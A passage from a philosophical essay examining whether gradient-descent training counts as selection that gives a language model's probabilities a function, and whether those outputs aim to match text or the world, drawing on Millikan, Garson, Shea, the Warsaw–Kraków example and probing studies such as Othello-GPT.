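The grower can also taste the grapes, so in each generation someone who knows what the vines are for can notice that the meter is wrong and ignore it. A loss function applies the same standard at every training step, usually with nobody checking the individual corrections, so a mistake in the code can shape the whole network before anyone notices. In breeding, selection rarely stays far from what the breeder intends for long, but Ziegler and colleagues' training run selected overnight for the opposite of what they intended.

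Finally, a grower chooses among many vines, while a training run usually changes a single network. This difference needn't matter for the dual-aspect theory, which doesn't require competitors, but it matters more for Millikan's direct functions, which belong to traits that, intuitively, won out over actual competitors.

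## Whether gradient descent is the kind of selection that gives functions

On an etiological theory, training can give a network's probabilities the function of being accurate only if training is selection or something close enough to it. It isn't obvious that ordinary pre-training is selection, because it repeatedly adjusts a single network rather than choosing among several.

### One update

Softmax turns a language model's scores for the tokens, called logits, into probabilities. If token i has the logit z_i, its probability is

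q_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j).

If token k comes next, the log loss is

−log q_k = −z_k + log Σ e^(z_j).

The slope of this loss is q_k − 1 for the logit of the token that occurred and q_i for each of the others. Training moves every logit against its slope, so the token that occurred goes up and the others go down. If token i has a true probability of p_i in this context, its average slope is

p_i(q_i − 1) + (1 − p_i)q_i = q_i − p_i.

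The earlier two-token result extends to a vocabulary of any size. The average push is zero for every token only when q equals p.

Suppose that after "She poured the", a network gives "tea" a probability of 0.9, "milk" 0.06 and "wine" 0.04, while the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Token that occurs | Slope for "tea" | Slope for "milk" | Slope for "wine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tea" (70%) | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
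| "milk" (20%) | 0.90 | −0.94 | 0.04 |
| "wine" (10%) | 0.90 | 0.06 | −0.96 |
| Average | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.06 |

Seven in ten updates make the network more overconfident about "tea". The updates that reduce its overconfidence are rarer but much larger, so on average the overconfidence falls.

The program then calculates how much a small change in each weight would change each logit, and uses this to convert the slopes for the logits into slopes for the weights. Because the network uses the same weights in many contexts, the pushes on them can cancel even when the probabilities are wrong. For example, if a small network can't distinguish two equally common contexts in which a token has true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, it will settle on 0.7 for both.

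Gradient descent uses the network's probabilities and one token from the page. It has no access to p, the true frequency, which matters only because tokens turn up at that frequency. It also doesn't need the value of the loss. A programmer could delete the line that calculates the loss for display, and the slopes would be the same.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed. When someone uses the network, there is no correct next token to compare its output with, and so no loss. If the network has an aim of accuracy, it has that aim without checking its output against it. An etiological theory can accept this, since a heart has its function without any check against its ancestors' survival, but the theory does require training to be the right kind of history.

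### No rivals and no offspring

The objection that learning is not selection is older than language models. Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, adapts an account by Hull, Langman and Glenn, on which selection is repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with the environment, where the interaction causes some variants to leave more copies than others. Sorting alone is not enough. Waves wear away the softer rocks on a beach and leave the harder ones, but a rock's hardness isn't *for* resisting waves. Kingsbury's explanation is that rocks have no descendants.

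Some learning may pass this test. A pigeon that gets food by pecking a button pecks it more often and does other things less often, so one could regard later pecks as descendants of earlier ones. But someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France may never have considered another capital. Kingsbury concludes that acquiring a belief this way is definitely not selection.

Pre-training resembles the reading case in that the page supplies the right token whatever the network predicted. However, the network always gives some probability to the alternatives, and changing its predictions usually takes many small corrections.

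Descendants are harder to find. Kingsbury proposes three necessary conditions for B to be a copy or descendant of A: they share properties, A causes B to exist, and B would lack some of those properties if A had lacked them. The network's state after 1,001 updates seems to meet all three in relation to its state after 1,000. But Kingsbury doesn't think the conditions are sufficient. Also, each state in a single training run has exactly one successor, so no state leaves more offspring than another.

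Such worries matter for theories of meaning as well as function. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that current language models have significant and under-examined difficulty meeting the selection-history requirement of teleosemantics.

### Calculation instead of trial

Writers who compare gradient descent to selection disagree about what the variants are. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) locates the variation in the random starting weights and says that training amplifies the patterns that reduce error. *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) looks at features, the patterns that parts of a network respond to, and argues that a gradient step evaluates them and reinforces the useful ones. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) treats the whole network as one entity that moves from state to state, and mentions the objection that the gradient biases the variation.

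Biased variation alone shouldn't disqualify gradient descent as selection, since breeders also plan their crosses. The order of events is a more serious problem. Zebra stripes spread because they had already deterred flies. In gradient descent, the program calculates a new weight from what the old weights did and what a small change *would* do, so the new weight has not yet improved any prediction when the program sets it. Like a piano tuner who hears a flat string and tightens it, the program makes the adjustment without trying several values and keeping the best.

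One could instead train a network by trial, changing all its weights slightly at random and keeping the change only if the loss falls. When the changes are very small, the sideways movements in those that are kept cancel on average, so the average step points straight downhill. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved more generally that, in the limit of small mutations, training by conditioned random mutation is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise, and its average over many runs is equivalent to gradient descent without the noise. Their simulations also showed the correspondence for mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

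If only trial and error gives functions, two networks could follow almost the same path to almost the same weights, and only one would end up with a function. That is awkward but consistent, since etiological theories already imply that an oar has a function and an identical piece of driftwood does not.

Engineers do try variants when they choose training settings. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) describes deep learning as two nested evolutionary procedures. An inner loop uses gradients to search for better weights, and an outer loop tries different training settings. If a lab trains twenty networks with different settings and keeps the one with the lowest loss on fresh text, it has selected that network over actual alternatives for its accuracy. But all twenty may already predict text well, in which case this choice doesn't explain most of the selected network's accuracy.

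### Competition inside one network

Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, defends a generalised selected-effects theory that doesn't require reproduction. On this theory, a trait's function is whatever activity made it multiply more than its rivals in a population or last longer than they did. Garson calls the second case differential retention. The rivals can exist inside a single individual. Neurons don't have offspring, but some outlast others because of their connections, and Garson thinks this can give them functions. Trial-and-error learning can also create functions, as when a baby learns that an especially piercing cry is better at getting its father's attention.

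This flexibility revives the objection about rocks, since harder rocks outlast softer ones. Garson first replied that the members of a population must affect one another's prospects, which rocks scattered on a beach don't do. Critics answered with the example of rocks that smash into each other as they roll down a mountain. The 2024 version requires the members to be of the same type and to affect each other's prospects by using common resources. Animals that drink from the same pool meet this requirement, but rocks in a rockfall don't, because a hard rock doesn't use anything that a soft one needs.

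A single training run has only one network, so whole networks can't satisfy the definition. Individual weights are poor candidates too, since training usually changes their values without removing any. Features are more promising, because some become influential while others fade, but the definition also requires a common resource.

Features might compete for the error that remains to be corrected. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and two features that are always active can both raise the logit of the first. Their activity levels are 1 and 0.1, and their weights start at zero. The average push on each weight is (p − q) times the feature's activity, where p is how often the first token occurs and q is the probability the network gives it. Both pushes therefore disappear once q reaches p. If p is 0.7, the logit has to reach 0.847. The stronger feature ends up supplying about 0.839 of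 this, and the weaker one about 0.008. On its own, the weaker feature would eventually have supplied all of it, but the stronger one removed the error that would have made the weaker one's weight grow.

Calling error a resource stretches the word, because Garson's examples are things like water and mating opportunities. But error resembles them in that one feature's gain leaves less for the other.

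Garson's definition also requires that the feature's activity *caused* its retention. The order of events matters less here than it did before, because retention concerns what happens to a feature after it appears. If a feature's influence makes q too high, later updates reduce that influence, and if it brings q to the right value, updates no longer push the influence up or down on average. So one can reasonably argue that competing features meet the definition, though this depends on a generous reading of "resource".

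Garson discusses an alternative from the philosopher Brandon Conley, who keeps the reproduction requirement and relies on Millikan's derived functions. On this view, a synapse (a connection between neurons) has no offspring but can get its function from the evolved mechanism that produces it. For a network, the corresponding mechanism is the training program, so the question of what engineers wanted when they chose it arises again.

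Requiring reproduction doesn't exclude every odd case, either. Garson cites Kenneth Schaffner's example of a machine that clones ball bearings. By accident, the smoother ones are more likely to fall into the gaps where the machine copies them. Smooth bearings come to outnumber the rest, but few people would say their smoothness has acquired a function.

### Learning from feedback

The philosopher Nicholas Shea doesn't look for a population in cases of learning. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, suggest that Shea's theory can account for representation in language models even though they didn't evolve. For Shea, an outcome that a system produces is one of its "task functions" if it meets two conditions:

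- The system produces the outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and under a range of relevant external conditions.
- Natural selection, learning or, in organisms, a contribution to survival has stabilised the production of that outcome. Deliberate design can take the place of this history.

Appealing to design won't help with original intentionality, because design depends on what designers have in mind. The learning clause might help. It requires that producing the outcome contributed, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it.

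Read strictly, this is a problem for log loss. When a network's probability is accurate, the updates to it average out to zero, so training doesn't strengthen it. Most of the learning comes from errors. But Shea explicitly includes learning from near misses and from the bad results of doing something else. For example, a rat in a water maze learns to reach a platform because missing it means a longer swim.

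With that extension, gradient descent fits the account closely. Suppose training has brought a probability to its true value of 0.7, and a run of unusual text moves it to 0.75. The average slope is then 0.05, so training pushes the probability back down. At 0.65 the slope is −0.05, so training pushes it up. Individual tokens keep disturbing the weights, so this correction helps to explain why the accurate disposition lasts.

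Gradient descent also closely resembles a kind of learning that Shea uses as a central example. People wearing prism goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees at first miss when they reach for a target. With repeated attempts, their errors shrink until they can touch it again. It would be odd to deny that the new way of reaching is for touching the target just because the brain adjusted it by correcting errors, without trying many rival movements.

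The correction a network receives depends on what it predicts, much as a rat's feedback depends on what the rat does. This is true even though the next word on the page is the same whatever the network predicts. Similarly, a student who marks a translation against an answer key gets feedback even though the key never changes. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, also treats supervised learning as driven by evaluative feedback, and finds it in systems ranging from language models to game-playing agents.

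The robustness condition partly deals with memorisation. A disposition to recite one much-copied document works for only a narrow set of inputs, so it is a weaker candidate for a task function than a disposition to give accurate probabilities across many kinds of text. But Shea's definition applies to what a whole system produces, so it doesn't directly assign a function to entropy neurons. Garson's definition suits such parts better.

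### Methods that do try variants

In evolutionary search, engineers might start with a hundred networks, score them on the same text, copy the best ten with small random changes, and repeat. If the score is log loss, more accurate networks leave more copies. The networks also compete for a limited number of places in the next generation. This process meets even Kingsbury's requirements, so an etiological theorist has little reason to deny that the surviving networks have the function of giving accurate probabilities.

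Reinforcement learning tries variants in a different place. The system samples an output, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. In a basic version of the method, the slopes after the system samples token k and receives reward r are

- r(q_k − 1) for the token it sampled;
- r·q_i for each of the others.

With a reward of 1, these slopes are exactly those for log loss. But in pre-training the writer of the page chose the token, while in reinforcement learning the token is sampled from the network's own probabilities. The outputs go through trial and error, like a pigeon's pecks, but the program still calculates the changes to the weights.

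| Definition | Log-loss training of one network | Reinforcement learning | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated copying with rival variants | Not met | Possibly met by repeated outputs | Met |
| Garson's differential retention | Arguably met by competing features | Arguably met by competing dispositions | Met |
| Shea's learning from feedback | Met, if correcting errors counts | Met | Needed only if individual networks learn |

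Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning doesn't. Systems of both kinds learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs, which is enough to meet the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what outputs are good for, and so produces systems that use their outputs to influence the inputs they get next. This is a good reason not to call a base model an agent, but things can have functions without being agents, as a thermometer can be for measuring temperature without pursuing any goal.

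### The same weights by chance

On an etiological theory, a network whose weights matched a trained network's by chance would have no function. If both networks assigned a probability of 0.9 to a token that occurs seven times in ten, that output could be a fault in the trained network but not in the one that matched it by chance.

Donald Davidson's Swampman, the best-known accidental double of a person, forms when lightning strikes a swamp. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they acquire it as he interacts with the world and learns from feedback. The chance network never learns from feedback in this way if its weights stay fixed, however long people use it. Its outputs could start to acquire a learned function only if someone trained it further.

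Historical theories therefore make a distinction that nobody could discover by examining the two files, and an interpretability researcher would get the same results from both networks. The philosopher Rosa Cao notes that such theories are in tension with intuitions about Swampman and with scientific practice, since researchers often attribute representations to a system without tracing its past.

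The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes two meanings of "optimised". Something is *historically* optimised if an optimisation process produced it, and *structurally* optimised if assuming that it has a purpose helps predict its features. The chance network is optimised only in the structural sense. The problem with accepting this as enough is that gas molecules somewhere in the universe may briefly spell out "1+1=2", and that pattern would then mean something too. The post finds a reasonable case for both options and treats the matter as a choice.

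The structural option also makes some faults hard to identify. One overconfident probability looks like a mistake in a network that is accurate almost everywhere. But if a network exaggerates everywhere by the same rule, its structure fits the purpose of exaggerating at least as well as the purpose of being accurate. Its training history can show whether it was trained to be accurate and failed, or was successfully trained to exaggerate.

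According to the post, Papineau replies to Swampman that a theory of what meaning actually is doesn't have to cover every imaginary case. An imaginary liquid that behaves just like water doesn't refute the claim that water is H₂O. The equivalent case for networks, in which random weights happen to match a trained network's, is extremely unlikely. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million weights. If each is stored in 16 bits, the chance that random bits would match all of them is about one in 2 to the power of two billion. Anyone who finds two identical weight files should conclude that one is a copy of the other, or that both come from the same source.

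### Copied files

On Millikan's account, a copied file can inherit a function if someone made the copy because the original predicted well. Such a copy also easily meets Kingsbury's three conditions. It has the same weights as the original, exists because of it, and would have been different if the original had been.

An automatic nightly backup is a harder case. The backup program copies good and bad models alike, so the copy doesn't exist *because* the original was accurate. Yet it would be strange if the backup had no function when the original has one. Millikan's theory can avoid this result by giving the backup a derived function, since the program's function is to make files that can replace the originals.

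Copying also makes clear what counts as damage. If a disk error changes a weight in a copied network from 0.7 to 0.9, the copy is damaged because the weight should match the original. A random file with the same contents would not be damaged, because it was not copied from anything.

Once training stops, a network's weights no longer vary, so there is nothing left to select among. That might be a reason to think its functions lapse. Biology has a similar problem when a trait stops varying for a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Peter Schwartz's suggestion that such a trait keeps its function as long as it is still useful. On that view, a frozen model's probabilities could keep the function of being accurate as long as accuracy remained useful.

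Copying could supply the selection that critics say is missing from training. If a lab repeatedly copies its most accurate models, trains the copies further and deletes the rest, the models have real rivals and descendants. However, this applies only to labs that work this way, and it can't explain how the first model got a function during its own training.

### Facts and definitions

Experiments could settle part of this dispute. Researchers could remove a feature early in training, continue the run, and see whether another feature develops to replace it. If this happened often, it would support the claim that features compete to correct the same errors. Researchers could also remove one kind of text from the later training data and check whether the network's probabilities for that text become less accurate. If so, continued correction was helping to keep them accurate.

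How much the starting weights matter is also an empirical question. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* cites the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which much of what gradient descent does is find the best subnetwork among the random starting weights. The more this is true of large language models, the more their training resembles selection from existing variants. If training mostly builds features that had no useful beginnings in the random weights, the piano tuner is a better comparison.

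Whether "selection" requires offspring and whether uncorrected error is a resource are questions of definition that no experiment can settle, though some definitions are better than others. Garson argues that a theory of function should broadly fit the way biologists use the word, so that hearts have functions and rocks don't. That test leaves room for disagreement about networks, which are neither organisms nor rocks. But anyone who denies that correcting errors can give a network's outputs a function of their own should be prepared to say the same about a person learning to reach while wearing prism goggles.

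## Whether the outputs are meant to match text or the world

Even if training gives a network's probabilities the function of being accurate, it may be unclear what they are supposed to be accurate about. A probability of 0.95 on "Warsaw" after "The capital of Poland is" could be an estimate of how often people write "Warsaw" there, or of how likely it is that Warsaw is the capital. Usually both figures are high, so the same output does well by either standard, and a training history full of such cases may not settle which standard applies.

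### What a frog snaps at

Philosophers discuss this problem using the example of a frog. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are mostly flies, and flies are food. The signal in the frog's visual system that triggers the snap could therefore mean that something small, dark and moving is nearby, that a fly is nearby, or that food is nearby. If an experimenter flicks a black pellet past the frog and it snaps, the signal was correct on the first reading and mistaken on the other two. Past successes don't easily settle which reading is right, because the frog's ancestors caught food by catching flies, and caught flies by snapping at small dark things.

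The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Millikan's answer, which is based on the mechanism that uses the signal. The frog's prey-catching system exists because it fed earlier frogs, and it fed them only when the signal coincided with food. So the signal means there is frog food here, and it is in error when a pellet triggers it.

Dretske raised a related difficulty about ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the sediment, where there is little oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can draw them upwards, where the oxygen kills them. The magnets may then be misrepresenting where the sediment is, or they may be correctly indicating the local magnetic field. The bacteria have no other way of finding the sediment, so any selection for tracking the sediment was also selection for tracking the field.

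A language model trained only on text is in a similar position, because it is connected to Poland only through what people write. As a solution, Dretske proposed that a creature represents the distant thing, rather than the intermediary, if it can learn any number of new ways to detect that thing. Philosophers still dispute whether this works.

### Warsaw and Kraków

The philosopher Iwan Williams applies the frog's lesson to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news gets little publicity at first, so most people still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and so does a language model that nobody has retrained. The model is now wrong if its task is to name capitals, but it does as well as before if its task is to predict text, because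 most people still write "Warsaw".

Log loss can measure the difference between matching text and matching the world. Suppose Kraków is now Poland's capital, but 95% of writers still put "Warsaw" and 5% put "Kraków". The table gives a network's average loss on their text, and its loss when the same probabilities are scored against the actual capital.

| Probability of "Warsaw" | Probability of "Kraków" | Average loss on the text (nats) | Loss against the fact (nats) |
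|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.05 |

A network that favours the true answer incurs an extra 2.65 nats of loss, on average, each time the sentence comes up. Further training on this text would push it back towards the outdated answer. The push is large, because the average slope for the score of "Warsaw" is q − p = 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90.

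Matching text and matching the facts can require different probabilities even before the capital moves. If 5% of writers always gave the same wrong name, a network that gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.999, which is reasonable for a well-established fact, would have an average loss of about 0.35, compared with 0.20 for a network that gave it 0.95.

Williams concludes that pre-training gives a model the task of producing probable text, because training depends on which words occur and not on whether they are true. Facts influence training through the text, since most people wrote "Warsaw" because Warsaw was the capital. But changing the capital without changing the text would leave every weight update the same, while changing only the text would alter the updates. The same comparison gives a different result for frogs, which would starve if dark pellets replaced the flies, however much the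 pellets looked like flies. The reasoning that says the frog's signal is about food rather than black dots therefore implies that a base model's outputs are meant to match text rather than the world.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further, arguing that because developers train language models to predict tokens from start to finish, any implicit beliefs the models have must be about statistical correlations between tokens. But what the whole system is for doesn't settle what every state inside it is about. A bookmaker who takes bets on a quiz show wants to predict what the contestants will say, whether or not it is true. Because contestants are often right, looking up the answers helps the bookmaker set the odds. The bookmaker's notes are about geography, say, even though they are used to predict what contestants will say.

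### Facts as a means to predicting text

A network could contain something like the bookmaker's notes. Williams imagines a model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from a representation of the real capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth, because a false answer is more probable in that text. Its output would then aim to match the text, while its internal state would aim to match the facts. After the move to Kraków, the model's 0.95 for "Warsaw" would be accurate as a prediction of text, although the state behind it would be out of date. But another model could give the same probabilities by relying directly on how often "Poland" and "Warsaw" occur together, without any state whose function is to match the world.

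In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) argue that language models can have internal states that are about the world. The title adapts the "symbol grounding problem" of the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every string of characters leads only to more strings. The same worry arises for language models if the vectors (lists of numbers) they compute with come from text alone.

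Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people have called grounding. Four of them are links to sensory states, links to other words, common ground between speakers, and links to a body of knowledge. They think the problem is really about the fifth, referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents. An internal state has this if:

- it carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long causal chain; and
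- a history of selection or learning has given it the function of carrying that information.

Text carries some information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, through books, instruments and other people. So most of the disagreement is about what a language model's function is. They accept that its "proximate" function is to predict the next token, but say it may also have "ultimate" functions that it performs by predicting tokens, such as describing the world correctly. They offer two arguments that training can establish these ultimate functions.

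### The argument from post-training

Suppose human judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Developers then adjust the model's weights to make the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. Internal states that help produce true answers survive this process because of the information they carry about the world, so carrying that information becomes their function. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the model needn't be very reliable. A state can have the function of tracking the capital of Poland even in a model that often makes things up.

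The philosopher Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure, which isn't what makes the models impressive, could determine whether their states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, since quite simple organisms have meaningful internal states. This seems right, because a short period of training can change what counts as success without adding much ability, as when a fluent mimic starts to get paid for accuracy.

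Like other historical theories, this one implies that two models with identical weights can differ in which of their states are grounded. One model might happen to get from pre-training alone the same weights that another got from pre-training and post-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the states grounded by post-training in the second model would not be grounded in the first.

Connecting a model to cameras or robots doesn't automatically change what its states are about, because the argument depends on the model's training history. SayCan is a robot system in which a language model breaks an instruction into steps that the robot can carry out. Nobody retrains the language model according to whether the robot succeeds, so on this view the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. The developers of RT-2, another robot system, trained its model further on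 robotic control, which favours states that carry information the robot needs to succeed.

### The argument from pre-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough by itself. The same fact can be stated in many ways. Suppose a body of text names the capitals of 200 countries in 1,000 kinds of sentence. A network that memorised every combination would have to store 200,000 items, while one that stored the capitals and the sentence patterns separately would need only 1,200. Because a network has a limited number of weights, training pushes it towards the compact solution, which may track whatever the text describes.

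Dretske's bacteria had only one way to find the sediment, but a stored capital used in 1,000 kinds of sentence isn't tied to any one of them, and further training could connect it to new ones. That makes it a better candidate for representing something beyond the immediate input, though all of these connections are still through text.

However, a piece of text most directly reflects what its writer believed. After the move to Kraków, a network predicts the text best by storing "Warsaw", because most writers still think that. Storing the fact is better when it explains many different beliefs. If a thousand people describe the same parade and each gets a different detail wrong, the parade's actual route will predict their accounts better than any one person's version. So compression favours tracking the facts when people's errors are scattered, and common opinion when everyone makes the same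 mistake.

### A board inside the network

The best evidence for the argument from pre-training comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A transcript of a game lists the squares the players chose, such as C4 and D3, but not the colours of the discs.

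Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A program had produced the games by choosing at random among the legal moves, so the best possible prediction spreads its probability evenly over those moves. Keeping track of the discs lowers the network's loss because it helps distinguish legal moves from illegal ones. If there are ten legal moves, the best prediction has an average loss of log 10, or 2.30 nats. A network that couldn't distinguish them from ten illegal moves would have to spread its probability over all twenty, and its loss would be 3.00 nats.

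Researchers looked for a representation of the board inside the network using probes, simple programs that learn to read a property from a network's internal activity. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Neel Nanda and colleagues found directions in the activity that mark squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. When they altered the activity so that a disc marked "yours" became "mine", without changing the transcript, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

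Suppose a row contains one of the player's own discs, then an opponent's disc, then an empty square. The player can legally move to the empty square because this traps the opponent's disc. If the middle disc were the player's, there would be nothing to trap in that row. So if the network uses its internal board to choose moves, changing the middle disc on that board to the player's should lower the probability the network gives to the empty square, unless another line also makes the move legal.

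This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe alone, because it shows that the network uses the board state to make its predictions. It also fits the requirement about history, because training favoured these internal states for helping to predict legal moves, and they could help only by matching the board.

It is less clear how far the Othello case applies to facts like the capital of Poland. A fixed rule determines the position of the discs from the list of moves, so the transcript already contains everything there is to know about the board, whereas no amount of text determines what the capital of Poland is. The training games also contained only legal moves, so the network never had a popular mistake to predict. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to produce states about the world only in limited domains, because ordinary text is messy and has few rigid rules behind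 it.

### What writers and raters believe

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* reaches a less generous conclusion from the same family of theories. It holds that the internal features of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects these features towards human beliefs, expressed in text and in ratings of outputs, rather than towards the world.

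The Warsaw case makes this plausible. Suppose a company collects ratings the week after the move from raters who haven't heard about it. They mark "Warsaw" as correct and "Kraków" as false. They mean to reward the truth, but the weights change exactly as they would have if Warsaw were still the capital. This is the test that counted against pre-training, with the raters' beliefs in place of the text.

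A defender of the argument from post-training could ask for better raters. If they checked every answer against an official register, the rewards would change soon after the capital changed, and the facts would help to explain which internal states survived. If a program checked a model's arithmetic, the rewards wouldn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the particular sums. Even ordinary raters make many mistakes that they don't share, so the truth may explain the overall pattern of their rewards, as with the parade. A model trained on ratings may therefore have states about the world in some subjects and states about common opinion in others, depending on the kinds of mistakes the raters made.

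Critics needn't think this makes the models useless. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can be competent in ways that matter in the world, and perhaps even understand things, without having states directed at the world.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes a more fundamental objection. Cojocariu accepts that training is a kind of selection, but argues that it selects language models for producing adequate language. Frogs that snapped at the wrong things went hungry, so the frog's signal was selected for how well it worked in the same world it is about. Raters have contact with the world, but the model receives only a number attached to a piece of text. On this view, the model has no connection to the world except the one it borrows from the raters. Cojocariu compares it to a map drawn from other maps by someone who has not visited the place.

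In Cojocariu's main example, settlers take an Earth-trained language model to Mars, where gravity is 0.38 times Earth's and "outside" now means a deadly place. The settlers' use of words gradually changes as their lives do, but the model will keep generating advice to step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states vary with text about a world, not with the world itself.

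But an astronaut who left Earth before Poland moved its capital would also go on saying "Warsaw". Her belief would be outdated, but it would still be about Poland rather than about atlases. States about the world can fail to keep up with it; otherwise misrepresentation would be impossible. So the Mars example doesn't show that the model's states are only about text. It doesn't show that they are about the world either, because what the English words mean makes the advice about fresh air false, whatever is going on inside the model.

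Cojocariu has a better point about how the astronaut learned those words. A child meets dogs before learning what "dog" means, and someone who reads about quarks already has many other words tied to experience. A text-only model has no such experience to start from. This difference is real, but it counts against Coelho Mollo and Millière only if representation requires such experience. The theories they rely on require information and a suitable history, and under Shea's theory, learning from feedback qualifies as such a history.

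The deployment account in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* does not depend on the argument about raters. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, "Warsaw" is wrong from the day of the move, even if every writer and rater still believes it.

| What is being judged | What it is supposed to match | Is "Warsaw" a fault just after the move? |
|---|---|---|
| A base model's output | Frequencies in text | No |
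| A state inside a base model that tracks capitals, if there is one | The real capital | Yes |
| A post-trained model's output, if raters' beliefs explain the rewards | What the raters believe | Not until they hear the news |
| A post-trained model's output, if the facts explain the rewards | The real capital | Yes |
| A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions | The real capital | Yes |

### An experiment that could tell them apart

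The table leaves open whether a given base model has any states that track capitals. Williams proposes a way to find out. Researchers have often found that the layout of a network's internal activity resembles something in the world. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, for example, could work out the rough coordinates of places from a network's activity when it processed the places' names. But resemblance alone doesn't show that the network represents that thing. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between some asteroids, and nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. More seriously, a layout might match a map only because it matches the statistics of language, which in turn match the map.

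So Williams asks whether the network's processing depends on the layout, and whether its success depends on how well the layout fits the world. An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick bears on the first question. They gave language models an example, that the capital of France is Paris, and asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the models added a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in other contexts, it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. The models seem to use a relation between vectors here, but it could stand for a relation between countries and cities or for one between their names.

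To decide between these, Williams suggests adjusting the layout in two ways: closer to the real relations between countries and capitals, or closer to the statistics of how the names occur together. The test requires cases where the two differ. For instance, people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja.

For a base model, success means predicting text, so the researchers should measure whether its next-token probabilities improve, not whether its answers are true. If a closer fit to the real capitals improves the predictions more than a closer fit to the word statistics, the layer tracks facts as a means to predicting text. If fitting the word statistics improves them more, the layer probably tracks the words. For a model that developers have trained to give true answers, the researchers should instead count true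 answers, and they could reach a different conclusion about the same layer.

Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023 with two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They used probes to find directions in the activity that corresponded to latitude and longitude, then moved the activity for a city towards or away from its correct coordinates. Moving it away made the models much worse at identifying the city's country, while moving it closer helped only a little, perhaps because the models were already near their best performance. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues scored the answers for truth, although neither model was trained on human feedback, and that they didn't change the fit to word statistics for comparison.

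Training has already brought the network close to the lowest loss it can reach, so adjustments can improve its predictions only slightly. It may therefore be best to compare the damage from adjustments of the same size in the wrong direction.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) trained probes on made-up descriptions of where objects were, then intervened on the models' activity to test whether they use the spatial information. They concluded that language models encode physical space in a simple, linear form. This supports the claim that the layout of the encoding matters to the processing, but to show that its fit to space is what matters, we would also need to find that a rival layout based on word statistics does worse.

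Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, shows how strong that rival is by repeating Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with static word vectors, which record only what other words a word tends to occur with. Each word has one fixed vector, and no network processes the name. R² is the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe can predict. With 39,585 places around the world, the static vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, while Gurnee and Tegmark had reported 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2.

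Much of the gap came from ambiguous names. Barenholtz used static vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, which gave two towns with the same name different vectors. These vectors predicted coordinates as well as the language model Pythia-2.8B did, and predicted the year historical figures died as well as Llama-2-7B did. On the original names, the language models did better mainly at putting places in the right country and people in the right century. None of the methods was good at ordering places within a country or people within a century, as a real map or timeline would require.

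*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation for map-like and timeline-like layouts in language models. How often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and words for times follow the same pattern. The paper proves that this pattern is enough to produce such layouts in simple word-vector models, and finds that the predictions also hold in larger language models.

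These results make maps a poor subject for Williams's test, because a layout that fits the word statistics will already fit the map quite well. Capitals that people seldom mention would make it much easier to tell the two kinds of fit apart. The results don't show that language models lack states about the world, since Barenholtz studied what a probe can read and left aside experiments that intervene on a model.

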